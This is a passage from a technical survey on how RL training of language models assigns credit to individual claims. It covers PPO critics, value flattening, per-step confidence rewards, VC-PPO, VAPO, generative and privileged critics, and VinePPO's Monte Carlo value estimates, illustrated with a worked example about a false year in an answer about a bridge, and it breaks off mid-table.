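The most direct test of whether a critic can identify false answers comes from ByteDance Seed, ByteDance's AI research group. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used PPO to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics problems, sampling 16 answers per problem. They set λ to 1 for both the policy and the critic. The critic started as a copy of the policy and was trained alone for the first 20 steps. After training, the researchers used the critic's value at the last token of an answer as the probability that the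 answer was right.

They compared this with models they had trained to state a confidence between 0 and 1 next to their answer. The main tests were BeyondAIME, which has 100 very hard competition-style problems, and SimpleQA, which has short questions about obscure facts. The smoothed calibration error measures the gap between confidence and accuracy without sorting answers into arbitrary bins, and a score of 0 is perfect. The AUC is the chance that a right answer has a higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

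| Source of confidence | BeyondAIME, calibration error | BeyondAIME, AUC | SimpleQA, calibration error | SimpleQA, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, before training | 0.632 | 0.715 | 0.821 | 0.561 |
| Stated, trained on whole answers | 0.177 | 0.902 | 0.459 | 0.704 |
| Critic's value at the last token | 0.061 | 0.881 | 0.665 | 0.734 |

On BeyondAIME, the critic was much better calibrated than any of the four models trained to state their confidence, whose calibration errors ranged from 0.166 to 0.220. Results were mixed on AIME, an easier competition. The critic had a higher error than the stated confidence in the table on the 2024 problems (0.070 versus 0.032) but a lower one on the 2025 problems (0.042 versus 0.077).

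The critic's calibration did not carry over to factual questions. The policy answered only 3.1% of the SimpleQA questions correctly, so the critic's error of 0.665 must mean that its values were far too high. The critic still ranked right answers above wrong ones slightly more often than the stated confidence did. It seems to have learned some general signs of a weak answer, but its predictions stayed at a level suited to mathematics. Wu and colleagues did not train a critic on factual verdicts, which would be the closer test for answers like the one about the bridge.

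Later work has used critics in a similar way for numerical forecasts. *From Critic to Confidence* (2026) designs the reward so that the critic's value tracks the size of the policy's error.

### Where the value falls

The value at the last token can help to judge an answer as a whole, but finding the false claim requires the values before it. Wu and colleagues also examined these earlier values and found that they didn't work as a measure of confidence in individual steps. The value fell when the text reached a contradiction, but not at the earlier mistake that had caused it. It rose when the policy verified a conclusion, but not at the steps that had established it. It also fell when the policy resorted to guessing, tried cases one by one, or made little progress while using up its token budget. They concluded that the critic was classifying the kind of text it saw, not checking whether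 each step was correct.

The evidence for this is slight. Wu and colleagues call the experiments preliminary, show two sample answers and don't report how often the pattern occurred. They left the critic out of their claim-level tests, so their results include no score for it to compare with the stated confidences.

They attribute the failure to the critic's objective, which is to predict whether the final answer will be right, not whether the current step is. This cannot be the full explanation, because in the bridge example the exact value also predicts only the final verdict, yet it falls to zero at the false year. A mistake in mathematics can lower the value less, because the policy may still correct it. But if the critic predicted the outcome accurately, its value would still fall wherever a mistake lowered the chance of success.

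Wang and colleagues found a case where the critic missed a mistake that ended nearly all chance of success. The answer correctly reached sin²x = 0, then claimed that x = 0 was the only solution, although every integer multiple of π satisfies the equation. Across this claim, their Monte Carlo estimate of the value fell by 0.992, while the critic's prediction rose by 0.036.

They then tested how common such misses were, using Qwen3-8B-Base on a mathematics task with 64 prompts. At each of five stages of training, they sampled eight answers per prompt and estimated the value at nine points in each answer, with 128 continuations per point. Between neighbouring points, the critic's prediction moved in the same direction as the estimate 50.34% of the time at the first stage and 45.91% at the last, about as often as expected by chance.

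Neither changes in the policy nor noise in the estimates explains the critic's poor accuracy well. The policy changes during training, so the critic is always out of date, but critics that Wang and colleagues trained for a fixed policy still got the direction right only 50.5% of the time. Discarding the noisiest comparisons raised the figure only to 51.2%. However, the points compared were a tenth of an answer apart, so each comparison could cover many steps. The figures therefore show that the critic misses the direction over long stretches of text, but are weaker evidence about single claims.

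*Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) calls the same weakness "value flattening". In its runs with Qwen3-4B-Base, the estimated values often jumped between nearby points in an answer, while most of the critic's predictions hardly changed. These critics were close to the flat one in the bridge example. As training went on, the critic got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but its predictions varied less within each answer. The same pattern would explain why Wu and colleagues got good confidence from the last token but poor guidance from the tokens before it.

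To explain the flattening, Li and colleagues split the critic's loss on an answer into two parts, where Var(v) is the variance of the predictions v across its tokens and v̄ is the average prediction over the answer:

$$L_V = (\bar{v} - R)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(v)$$

The second part grows when predictions differ within the answer, so they call it an implicit penalty on variation. The penalty comes from using the same verdict as the target at every token.

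This only rewrites the usual loss, though, and over enough data the exact critic still has the lower loss. If the value changes only at the ends of claims, the average squared error on the bridge question is about 0.18 for the exact critic and 0.25 for the flat one. Nearly all of that gap comes from recognising whether the year is right. A critic that can't do this can barely reduce its loss by varying its predictions, and on any single answer, variation that doesn't match the truth increases the loss.

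Li and colleagues also point out that neighbouring positions share all their text except one token, so the critic represents them similarly and they produce similar updates. Computing a loss on every token is therefore largely redundant and tends to make neighbouring predictions more alike. A similar problem appeared in FrozenLake, a simple game in which an agent must cross a grid without falling into holes. When the researchers enlarged the grid and kept the training settings fixed, the critic's predictions became smoother and less accurate.

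These two studies do not independently confirm each other, since they share several authors and both test critics on mathematics with a single final result. Both also propose redesigned critics, which the next section covers. Neither tested a critic on a long factual answer, where a false claim may lead to no later contradiction and the critic would have even less evidence of the error.

### Stating a confidence for each claim

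Wu and colleagues found a more successful way to get claim-level confidence from verdicts on whole answers. They prompted the model to reason privately and then write its solution in steps, giving each step a confidence between 0 and 1 and a short explanation of any doubt. They ignored the private reasoning because confidence is ambiguous there. A step that correctly spots an earlier mistake may still make a successful solution look less likely.

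Nobody labelled the steps during training. A rule combined their confidences into a single number p for the whole answer, and the reward was

$$R = v - (p - v)^2$$

where v is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer is right with probability q, the expected reward is 2pq − p², which is highest when p equals q. The model therefore does best by reporting its true chance of being right.

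Wu and colleagues tried two rules for combining the step confidences into a single confidence p. The product rule multiplies them, which is correct if the steps succeed or fail independently and the answer is right only when every step is. The minimum rule takes the lowest one. They compare the rules on a wrong answer with ten steps, each with a confidence of 0.8. Under the product rule, p is about 0.11, so the answer loses only 0.01 in reward, even though the individual confidences may be far too high. Under the minimum rule, p is 0.8 and the loss is 0.64. To bring p down to 0.11, the model has to give at least one step a confidence of 0.11.

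The minimum rule pushes doubt onto the weakest claim because only the lowest confidence affects the reward. The product rule lets the model spread its doubt across claims. In the bridge example, accurate confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.95 have a product of 0.487, the true chance of a pass. But four confidences of about 0.84 have the same product and earn the same expected reward, and they don't show that the year is the doubtful claim.

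The minimum rule also distorts confidence, because the reward is highest when the lowest confidence is 0.487, while the right confidence for the year is 0.60. The model would earn the same reward by giving 0.487 to the designer instead, so whether it gives the low number to the year depends on what it can already tell about its own mistakes.

To compare the rules, the researchers used the AUC, now applied to true and false steps, and the SNR gain, where SNR stands for signal-to-noise ratio. For a threshold t, they count a step as asserted if its confidence is at least t and as flagged if it is lower. Acc(t) is the share of all steps that are asserted and true, and Hal(t) is the share that are asserted and false. The gain compares the ratio of the two across all thresholds with the ratio when the model asserts everything:

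$$\text{SNR gain} = \log\left(\frac{\int_0^1 \mathrm{Acc}(t)\,dt \,\big/ \int_0^1 \mathrm{Hal}(t)\,dt}{\mathrm{Acc}(0)\,/\,\mathrm{Hal}(0)}\right)$$

A step with confidence p counts as asserted at every threshold up to p, so the formula simplifies to the logarithm of the ratio of average confidence in true steps to average confidence in false ones.

| Qwen3-4B on BeyondAIME | SNR gain | AUC | Calibration error | True steps, % |
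|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.027 | 0.617 | 0.456 | 55.8 |
| Product rule | 0.183 | 0.741 | 0.311 | 49.7 |
| Minimum rule | 0.301 | 0.788 | 0.258 | 53.7 |

With natural logarithms, the minimum rule's gain of 0.301 means that confidence was about 35% higher on average for true steps than for false ones. The difference was about 20% for the product rule and 3% for the untrained model. The product rule did better on confidence in the whole answer, with a calibration error of 0.166 compared with 0.220 for the minimum rule. This fits the example, where accurate step confidences multiply to the correct probability for the whole answer, but many sets of inaccurate confidences have the same product.

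The improvement over the untrained model is the more important result, because it shows that verdicts on whole answers can teach a model something about which of its claims are false. However, the size of the improvement may be overstated. GPT-5 judged whether each step was correct, and the researchers told it whether the final answer was right. This could have biased its judgements towards the outcome, which training had also rewarded the confidences for predicting. Even with the minimum rule, the confidences were off by about a quarter on average.

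The minimum rule might also outperform the product rule by less on factual answers. Wu and colleagues attribute the product rule's weakness to steps that tend to fail together, as when one solution contains several errors. Claims about a bridge's designer and its length are closer to independent. The claim-level tests covered only mathematics, and the researchers used the confidences to highlight doubtful steps for a reader, not to compute separate advantages for each step's tokens.

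## Critics rebuilt for long answers

An ordinary critic often fails to detect where an answer goes wrong, and researchers have tried to fix this. One group changed how the critic starts out and how the verdict reaches it. Another had the critic reason in writing before giving a value, and a third showed it information that the policy can't see, such as a reference solution. All three trained policies on mathematics, puzzles or code, and none tested a policy on long factual answers, so their results are only indirect evidence about answers like the one on the bridge.

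### Training the critic before the policy

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025), Yuan, Yue and colleagues used PPO to train Qwen2.5-32B on competition mathematics that needs long chains of reasoning. With common settings, the model's answers became much shorter soon after training began, and its accuracy fell. The researchers traced the collapse to two faults in the critic.

The first fault comes from starting the critic as a copy of a reward model. A reward model learns to score an answer at its last token, and it tends to give lower scores at earlier tokens because an unfinished answer looks like a poor one. When used as a critic, its prediction rises as the answer gets longer, even if the content is no better than average, and each rise adds to the advantages.

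Suppose the critic's prediction for the bridge answer rises steadily from 0.1 before the first token to 0.5 before the last. With λ = 0.95, the first token gets an advantage of about +0.10 and the last gets −0.50, although both belong to the same failed answer. Yuan and colleagues also found the highest advantages on the earliest tokens in their own runs, and concluded that this pattern taught the model to stop early.

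Their remedy is value pretraining. They freeze the policy, sample answers from it, and train the critic to predict the verdicts with λ = 1. They start training the policy once the critic's error levels off. The error fell quickly at first, which they interpret as the predictions moving into the right range, and then slowly, presumably as the critic learned which tokens help. The slower phase mattered for the policy. After 100 steps of policy training, accuracy on AIME was 20.6% with 50 steps of pretraining and 30.1% with 100. With 150 steps it was only 25.1%, possibly because the critic had overfitted.

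The second fault is that the verdict fades in the critic's own training targets when λ is below 1, and the fading becomes severe in long answers. Yuan and colleagues therefore use λ = 1 for the critic and a lower λ for the policy, where it speeds up learning by reducing noise. They call the full method Value-Calibrated PPO (VC-PPO).

They argue that the separate settings add no bias to the policy's update. But their derivation shows only that the prediction before a token drops out on average. When λ is below 1, errors in later predictions can still bias the update.

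*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from an overlapping team at ByteDance, keeps both changes and adapts the policy's λ to the length l of each answer:

$$\lambda_{\text{policy}} = 1 - \frac{1}{0.05\, l}$$

This gives 0.98 for an answer of 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for one of 10,000. The weights on later errors add up to roughly 5% of the answer's length, so each token's advantage depends mainly on the critic's predictions over the next 5% of the answer.

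The table shows the percentage of AIME problems solved in each study. The two columns are not comparable because the studies started from different models and used different training settings.

| Training | VC-PPO study | VAPO study |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5.6 | 5 |
| Method without a critic | 35.8 (GRPO) | 50 (DAPO) |
| Full method | 41.9 | 60 |
| Full method without value pretraining | not reported | 11 |
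| Full method without separate λ | 29.4 | 33 |
| Full method without length-adapted λ | not used | 45 |

Value pretraining made the largest difference in VAPO. Without it, training collapsed much as it had with ordinary PPO. VAPO's lead over DAPO, which scores whole answers as GRPO does, is only partly due to the critic. VAPO also includes a term that imitates correct answers, and without that term it scored 54. With a longer limit on answers, VC-PPO beat GRPO by 48.8% to 38.9% on AIME, but the two were within a point on science questions and programming problems.

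Neither study measured whether the critic's value falls at a mistake, but the tests of the policy's λ offer some indirect evidence. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, AIME accuracy was 41.3% with λ = 0.95 and 41.9% with λ = 0.99, but only 29.4% with λ = 1. At 0.95, the verdict has almost no direct effect on the training signal for most tokens of a long answer, so the policy must have learned largely from changes in the critic's predictions. It could hardly have done so well if those changes were pure noise.

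This fits poorly with Wang and colleagues' finding that critics did little better than chance even when trained for a fixed policy, which is essentially what value pretraining does. But the studies used different models, and Wang and colleagues compared widely spaced points. A critic might give useful guidance over shorter stretches, but nobody has tested this on the VC-PPO or VAPO critics.

Other researchers have merged the critic with the model that supplies the reward. In *PRETRAIN VALUE, NOT REWARD*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a value model once on scored answers and kept it frozen while the policy learned. This cut memory use by 30–40% and training time by 30–45%, with equal or better results on general chat benchmarks. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) trained a reward model to predict its own final score at every token, so it could also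 serve as the critic. Using one frozen model for both jobs cut peak memory by 27% and the time per step by 19%. In one example, where an answer listed the Fibonacci numbers but gave 10 in place of 8, the model's score dropped sharply at the 10 and partly recovered over the correct numbers that followed.

### Reasoning before giving a value

Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bringing Value Models Back* that better training may not be enough, because an ordinary critic does too little computation. It reads the text in one forward pass (a single run through a fixed number of layers) and outputs a number.

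Their argument combines two results from complexity theory. The first shows that what a transformer computes in a single pass, at limited numerical precision, falls within TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits of constant depth can solve. The second constructs decision problems whose best achievable value is as hard to compute as anything in P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Most theorists believe that TC⁰ is smaller than P. If so, no transformer of constant depth and polynomial size can compute all of these values in one pass. A model that first writes out intermediate steps can compute everything in P, if it can write enough of them.

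The theorem doesn't prove that ordinary critics fail because they lack depth. Its hard cases are specially constructed, and values for mathematics problems or factual answers may not be among them. It also concerns exact values under the best possible policy, while a PPO critic only needs good estimates for the current policy. The written reasoning may have to grow with the problem, but Shan and colleagues limit theirs to 1,024 tokens, and they acknowledge this gap between theory and practice. In the bridge example, the obstacle is more likely to be missing knowledge. A critic that knows the date needs little computation to check a year, and further reasoning may not supply a date it never learned.

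Their method, Generative Actor-Critic (GenAC), splits an answer into segments of about 120 tokens. For each partial answer, the critic writes an analysis and then a score from 0 to 10, which the method divides by 10 to get a value. The prompt also tells the critic how large the policy is and how often it has recently succeeded, because the same partial answer has a higher value for a stronger policy. The critic first imitates analyses written by GPT-5, then learns by reinforcement. Its reward for a prediction v̂ is

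$$1 - (R - \hat{v})^2$$

where R is the verdict. GPT-5 itself was a poor critic. Its mean squared error was 0.129, compared with 0.051 for the trained 8-billion-parameter critic. Training without the GPT-5 examples reached 0.056, so most of the critic's accuracy came from the verdicts.

To test the theory, the researchers trained critics of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the values of a fixed policy, with ten runs at each size. Ordinary critics did not improve reliably with size and varied widely between runs. Generative critics had lower errors at every size, and their errors fell as model size increased. This is what the theory predicts, but the generative critic also keeps the output layer from its original language training and uses more computation for each prediction. Either difference could explain part of the improvement.

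The next table compares the two kinds of critic. For the first four rows, the researchers estimated the true values by finishing each partial answer many times. The other rows show how often the critic picked the best of several candidate segments.

| Test | Ordinary critic | Generative critic |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, training-type mathematics | 0.067 | 0.053 |
| Squared error, MATH500 | 0.131 | 0.080 |
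| Squared error, AIME 2024 | 0.052 | 0.025 |
| Squared error, GPQA (science) | 0.058 | 0.030 |
| Best of 2 segments (chance 50%) | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| Best of 4 segments (chance 25%) | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| Best of 8 segments (chance 12.5%) | 20.4% | 33.2% |

Choosing between segments is the task closest to credit assignment. The generative critic was clearly better at it, but still missed the best of eight about two-thirds of the time. The science questions tested only the critic, because the policy was trained only on mathematics.

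The policy improved much less than the critic. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 51.9% with GenAC, 50.4% with VC-PPO and 50.2% with GRPO. Two more runs of VC-PPO raised its mean to 50.9%, and its best run reached 51.2%. Shan and colleagues report only one run of GenAC, so its lead of about one point is weak evidence. Their listed settings also use λ = 1 for the policy, which was the worst setting in Yuan and colleagues' tests, so VC-PPO may have been at a disadvantage.

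Shan and colleagues estimate that each training step takes 2.1 times as much computation as PPO and 3.8 times as much as GRPO. Their segments are at least 64 tokens long, so the whole 60-token bridge answer would be one segment, and its four claims would share one advantage. Scoring each 15-token claim separately, with the average 300 tokens of analysis each time, would take about ten times as much computation as PPO, estimated the same way.

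### Showing the critic what the policy can't see

If the critic's problem is missing knowledge, a developer can give it the reference answer. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *LE CRITIQUE*, call a critic with such extra information a privileged value function. The policy still writes its answer from the prompt alone. The critic reads the prompt, the partial answer h and the extra information z, and each token's advantage is

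$$A_t = R - V(h_t, z)$$

At first sight, this looks like letting the answer leak into training. The reason it can leave the policy's average update unchanged is that the critic's prediction is only a baseline, a number subtracted from the verdict. Its average effect on the update, over all the tokens y that the policy might write next, is

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid h)\, V(h,z)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid h) = V(h,z)\, \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid h) = 0$$

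The first step works because a probability times the gradient of its logarithm is the gradient of the probability itself. The last step works because the probabilities always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. V can come out of the sum only if it is the same whichever token the policy picks, so the extra information must be independent of that choice, given the text so far.

A reference solution meets this condition, as do other rollouts for the same prompt and their rewards, but the current answer's verdict doesn't. A critic given that verdict could predict 0 for every failing answer and 1 for every passing one. Every advantage would then be zero, and the policy would learn nothing.

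In theory, extra information can improve the best possible prediction but never worsen it. In the bridge example, it would not change that prediction, because the opening year is a fixed fact that the exact values in the earlier tables already take into account. It could still help a real critic get closer to those values, because the critic could compare the written year with the reference instead of relying on memory.

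Venkatraman and colleagues trained 4-billion-parameter models and compared the group's mean reward, an ordinary critic and a privileged critic as baselines. The privileged critic received the correct answer on Reasoning Gym, a collection of short reasoning puzzles, and the solved grid on Sudoku. On CodeIO, where the model predicts the inputs or outputs of programs, the privileged critic received three other rollouts and their rewards.

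The privileged critic led to the highest final reward in every setting. Its lead over the ordinary critic was largest on Sudoku, where judging a half-filled grid without the solution means solving much of the puzzle. On CodeIO, the ordinary critic did slightly worse than the group mean. The rewards are averages over two or three runs on the training tasks, so they don't show how well the policies would do on new kinds of problem.

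To measure the accuracy of the values, the researchers used explained variance:

$$EV = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(R - V)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}$$

A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than predicting a constant. The privileged critic scored higher than the ordinary one in every setting, and the difference was again largest on Sudoku. This measure doesn't show whether a critic can locate an error, because a critic can score well just by telling easy prompts from hard ones. On the bridge question alone, even the exact critic would score only about 0.28, because much of the answer comes before the year, which determines the verdict.

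Training with either kind of critic took two more machines than training with the group mean, and each machine had eight H200 processors. The critics used four machines instead of two on Reasoning Gym, five instead of three on CodeIO and six instead of four on Sudoku. All three methods used the same number of answers, but only the two critics used the same computing power.

The same paper proposes TETHER, a safeguard against critics that are still inaccurate. It mixes the critic's value with the average reward of the other answers in the group, and sets the proportions by how well each has predicted recent verdicts. Training starts with the group average alone and shifts towards the critic as the critic improves. TETHER beat the ordinary critic on all four tasks, which included formal proofs, but did worse than the group average on Sudoku.

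For the bridge answer, the privileged critic could receive a reference stating that the bridge opened in 1931. Its value estimate would stay near 0.57 through "19" and could drop to 0 at "13". The web pages saved for each prompt before Binary RAR training could supply such references without biasing the update. The passages that the retrieval step picks for each finished answer would not be safe inputs, because the selection depends on what the answer says and could reveal claims that the policy has not yet written.

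Even if the critic's estimate dropped correctly, the blame would not fall only on the year. Venkatraman and colleagues use λ = 1 in their main experiments, and at that setting, training with even an exact critic penalises the correct designer and river almost as heavily as the year. In a side experiment on Reasoning Gym, a λ of about 0.9999 gave clearly higher rewards than 1, but over 60 tokens the two settings assign blame in almost the same way.

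VAPO's formula would set λ to about 0.67 for an answer this short. If the critic's values were accurate, the year would get an advantage of −0.57, while the designer would get +0.026 and the river +0.056. The words just before the year would still get some of the blame, with the last one getting −0.38.

Nobody has tried this combination, and it would lose the guarantee against bias. If the reference had the wrong year, a privileged critic with λ = 1 would only make the updates noisier. With λ = 0.67, the critic's value estimate would drop when the policy wrote the correct year, and training would make that year less likely even though the verdict was 1.

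## VinePPO and Monte Carlo value estimates

A critic predicts the score an unfinished answer will eventually get. A developer can also measure this directly by having the policy finish the answer several times and averaging the scores. VinePPO, by Kazemnejad and colleagues, uses these Monte Carlo value estimates, and it outperformed PPO on mathematics in less total training time. On a factual answer, the same procedure would reliably find the first false claim, but it would require dozens of extra fact-checks.

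### How VinePPO works

VinePPO keeps PPO's clipped update and replaces only the critic. The policy writes an answer, and a rule splits it into steps. In GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, each line is a step. In MATH, a harder set of competition problems, the rule also splits at punctuation outside formulas and tries to divide any step longer than 100 characters.

At each boundary, the program feeds the text so far back to the policy and samples K new endings. A checker scores each completed answer, and the average score is the value estimate:

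$$\hat{V}(s_b) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(\eta_k)$$

Here s_b is the text up to boundary b, η_k is the k-th completed answer and R is its score. The advantage of the step that follows is the change in the estimate:

$$\hat{A}_b = \hat{V}(s_{b+1}) - \hat{V}(s_b)$$

After the last step, the answer's own score replaces the estimate. Every token in a step gets that step's advantage, and steps with zero advantage are excluded from the update. The extra endings are used only to estimate values, not to train the policy.

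These estimates are noisy but unbiased, even with K = 1, because the endings come from the policy whose value they measure. Sampling errors average out over many answers, while a critic can make the same mistake on every similar text.

Restarting from text does not restore the model's internal state exactly, because rounding depends on how the software groups its calculations. In *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, Matteson (2026) measured the effect on GSM8K at tokens where the model's two most likely choices had similar probabilities. Each credit estimate compared the success rates after the two choices. In the main test, restarting from text changed the estimate's sign, or moved it to or from zero, in 33.8% of the cases where at least one run gave a nonzero estimate. Repeating the run from the saved state did so in 15.1%.

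The changes had no clear direction, and they disappeared with software whose rounding does not depend on grouping. They should therefore matter little to VinePPO, which averages over many answers, but they could mislead a study that singles out individual tokens. Matteson develops a tool for saving model states and declares this as a conflict of interest. Zhang recommends that such studies repeat identical restarts and report how much the results differ.

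### Results on mathematics

Kazemnejad and colleagues trained RhoMath 1.1B and DeepSeekMath 7B on each dataset, with K = 9. VinePPO had the highest test accuracy in all four combinations of model and dataset, ahead of PPO, GRPO and three other methods. Its lead was larger on MATH, where the 7B model reached 42.8% with PPO. The 1.1B model's accuracy rose as K increased from 1 to 3 to 9.

Sampling the endings made each training step slower, but VinePPO needed fewer steps to match PPO's best accuracy on MATH.

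| Model | PPO, seconds per step | VinePPO, seconds per step | Reduction in steps | Reduction in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B | 80 | 380 | 9 times | 3.0 times |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 312 | 583 | 2.8 times | 1.51 times |

The figures for the 7B model are consistent with one another. For the 1.1B model, taking a ninth as many steps, each 4.75 times as long, would cut training time by a factor of 1.9, so the reported factor of 3.0 is less certain. VinePPO also avoids the 112 GB of memory that a 7B critic needs during training.

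The researchers then compared both kinds of estimate with reference values from 256 completions per step, using the 7B model on MATH. They counted an estimate as correct if it was within 0.05 of the reference value. The critic's accuracy started low and rose to 65%, while VinePPO's stayed between 70% and 90%. For most of training, the critic did little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps. Yet its explained variance was between 0.7 and 0.9, which would normally indicate a good critic.

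VinePPO's accuracy is high because most steps in mathematics problems barely change the chance of success, and many partial solutions are almost certain to succeed or fail. An estimate from nine endings can only be a multiple of 1/9. If the true value is 0.5, the nearest possible estimates are 0.444 and 0.556, which are both too far off to count as correct. At the bridge answer's value of 0.57, only about 26% of estimates would count as correct.

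Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Segment Policy Optimization*, reduced the computation by using fewer boundaries. They placed one after every five tokens that the policy had given a low probability, since the value is more likely to change there, and applied each advantage only to those tokens. With RhoMath 1.1B on GSM8K, this method reached 56.7%, compared with 45.7% for GRPO. It also beat VinePPO and spent less time on sampling. However, restricting GRPO's shared signal to low-probability tokens raised its score to 53.6%, so most of the gain was available without any value estimates.

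This restriction would suit the bridge answer, because the policy gives any particular wrong year a probability of at most 0.40, and the words around it are probably more predictable. But a false year that the policy wrote with a probability of 0.95 would receive no penalty.

Guo and colleagues consider VinePPO impractical for long solutions, so they arranged the samples in a tree. The policy writes six openings, continues each in six ways, and finishes each continuation in six ways. A segment's value is the average score of the endings below it, and its advantage is that value minus the average value of the alternatives at the same point. The policy trains on the segments in the tree, so the endings are used for training as well as for estimating values. On 500 MATH problems, the method scored 73.6% against GRPO's 62.0% with a context of about 2,000 tokens, but only 84.8% against 84.0% with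 32,000.

### The bridge answer with nine completions

Suppose the four claims about the bridge are the steps. After the false year, every completion contains a false claim, so all nine fail and the estimate is exactly 0. Before the year, each completion passes with probability 0.57, and the standard error of the average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.57 \times 0.43}{9}} \approx 0.17$$

The third claim therefore gets −0.57, give or take 0.17, so VinePPO would almost always penalize it. All 15 of its tokens get this penalty, including the 13 that contain no error. The true claim about the length gets exactly 0.

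The credits for the first two claims are too small to distinguish from sampling noise. The credit for naming the designer, +0.026, is the difference between two noisy estimates, so its standard error is 0.24, nine times the credit. In about 36% of answers that name the right designer, that claim would receive a penalty. Reducing the standard error to the size of the credit would take about 760 completions at each boundary.

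Averaging over answers helps, but it takes a lot of compute. With VinePPO, the designer's average credit would match its standard error after about 84 answers, compared with the 380 calculated earlier for a shared signal. Each of those 84 answers requires nine completions at each of four boundaries, including the start, so the verifier would have to score about 3,100 texts instead of 380. For this lesson, sampling more answers and keeping the shared signal would take less compute.

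The 36 completions for one 60-token answer add up to 1,350 tokens. This total grows roughly with the square of the answer's length, so an answer with 30 claims of 15 tokens each would need 270 completions and about 63,000 extra tokens.

In mathematics, a checker only has to compare the final result with a reference, which takes almost no time. Checking facts is much slower. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues note that VeriScore can take several minutes per response, so 36 more checks could add hours of computing for each answer, though many could run in parallel.

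Most of those checks would be unnecessary for a factual answer. A half-finished factual answer already contains claims that a verifier can check, whereas the policy has to finish a half-finished mathematics solution before there is a result to score. The developer could submit the first two claims and get a 1, then submit the first three and get a 0. This would identify the third claim, the year, as the error with two extra calls instead of 36, but it would not show how likely the policy was to get the year right.

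Monte Carlo estimation is even harder for a long answer with an all-or-nothing verdict. In the earlier example with 30 claims, the value at the start is 0.042. There is a 68% chance that all nine completions from the start would fail, making the estimate 0 before the first claim. In that case, if the first claim were false, the estimate could not fall further and the claim would get no penalty.

A brief search found no study that trains a model on factuality verdicts for completed partial answers. The closest work it found was *Enhancing Hallucination Detection via Future Context* (2025), which samples sentences that could follow a given sentence and shows them to a model to help it judge whether the original sentence is accurate. The method detects errors but doesn't train the model that made them.

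### A second false claim

Under an all-or-nothing verdict, a second false claim gets no blame even when values are exact, and Monte Carlo estimates have the same limit. In one example from Kazemnejad and colleagues, the problem gave formulas for f(x) and g(f(x)) and asked for g(4). The policy set out to find f(4) instead of the x for which f(x) is 4, and this step got −0.6. All later steps got 0, including the last, where the policy made a new mistake by substituting 5 for x when its own reasoning called for 4.

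If the reward is the share of claims that are true, a later falsehood still lowers the reward. In the next table, the bridge answer gives a false length as well as a false year. The table shows each claim's exact credit and the standard error with nine completions.

| Claim | All-or-nothing verdict | Share of true claims |
|---|---|---|
| Designer (true) | +0.026 ± 0.24 | +0.013 ± 0.07 |
| River (true) | +0.057 ± 0.23 | +0.025 ± 0.07 |
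| Year (false) | −0.57 ± 0.17 | −0.15 ± 0.05 |
| Length (false) | 0 ± 0 | −0.24 ± 0.02 |

With the share as the reward, the penalties for both false claims are clearly larger than the noise. The false claim about length gets the larger penalty because the policy usually gets the length right. The credits for the true claims are still smaller than their standard errors.

### When one falsehood leads to another

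The claims about the bridge are independent, but in other answers one false claim can make later ones more likely. The drop in value at the first false claim then also includes the expected penalty for the later ones.

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) found signs of such a chain in ChatGPT and GPT-4. The researchers asked the models 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. The models nearly always began with "yes" or "no", and when this was wrong, they justified it with false claims. For example, GPT-4 stated that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but in a separate conversation it denied that 13 is a factor. When asked about their own false claims in this way, ChatGPT rejected 67% of them and GPT-4 87%. The researchers hypothesize that the models made these claims to stay consistent with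 their first answer.

The percentages may overstate what the models knew. The researchers asked the models to recheck only false claims, so a model that tended to answer "no" would also appear to recognise its errors. Asking the models to reason before answering removed all errors on the senator questions and cut them to at most 10% for primes and 30% for flights. Many newer models reason first by default, so they may be less prone to this pattern. The researchers also expected snowballing in open-ended text, but did not test it.

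To see how values would divide the blame, suppose the fourth claim in the bridge answer gives the year of the fiftieth anniversary instead of the length. The anniversary year is right 95% of the time after a true opening year, but only 10% of the time after a false one. If the reward is the share of true claims, a false opening year lowers the value by 0.28, compared with 0.15 when the claims were independent. A false anniversary year then lowers it by only another 0.025, because that error was already 90% likely.

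This division of blame is useful for reducing the total number of false claims, since correcting the opening year would usually correct the anniversary as well. But it does little to train the policy not to build on its own mistakes. A verifier that marked each claim would penalise both errors equally. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) similarly distinguishes a step that introduces false information from reasoning that has already entered a "hallucinated state".

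Values can also reward a retraction. Suppose the policy corrects a false year 10% of the time, and the verifier accepts the corrected answer as true. Under an all-or-nothing verdict, the value after the false year is 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095. Writing the correction raises the value to 0.95, so the correction earns +0.855. The policy cannot gain by making mistakes just to correct them, because a corrected answer gets the same final score as one that was right from the start. If the verifier still counts the retracted year as an error, the correction earns nothing. Zhang and colleagues saw GPT-4 admit and revise an initial mistake in only a few cases, so a policy might rarely sample a correction to learn from.

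### Estimates from answers already sampled

In *Hista and Numca* (2026), Chen, Dong and colleagues tried to estimate values without extra completions. Both methods use the other answers the policy has already written for the same prompt. Numca groups partial answers that contain the same numbers so far and averages their final scores. Hista compares the model's internal representations of partial answers and averages the final scores of the most similar ones, giving closer matches more weight.

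The researchers measured the average error of each method against values from 20 completions, with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as the policy.

| Method | Mathematics | Science | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|
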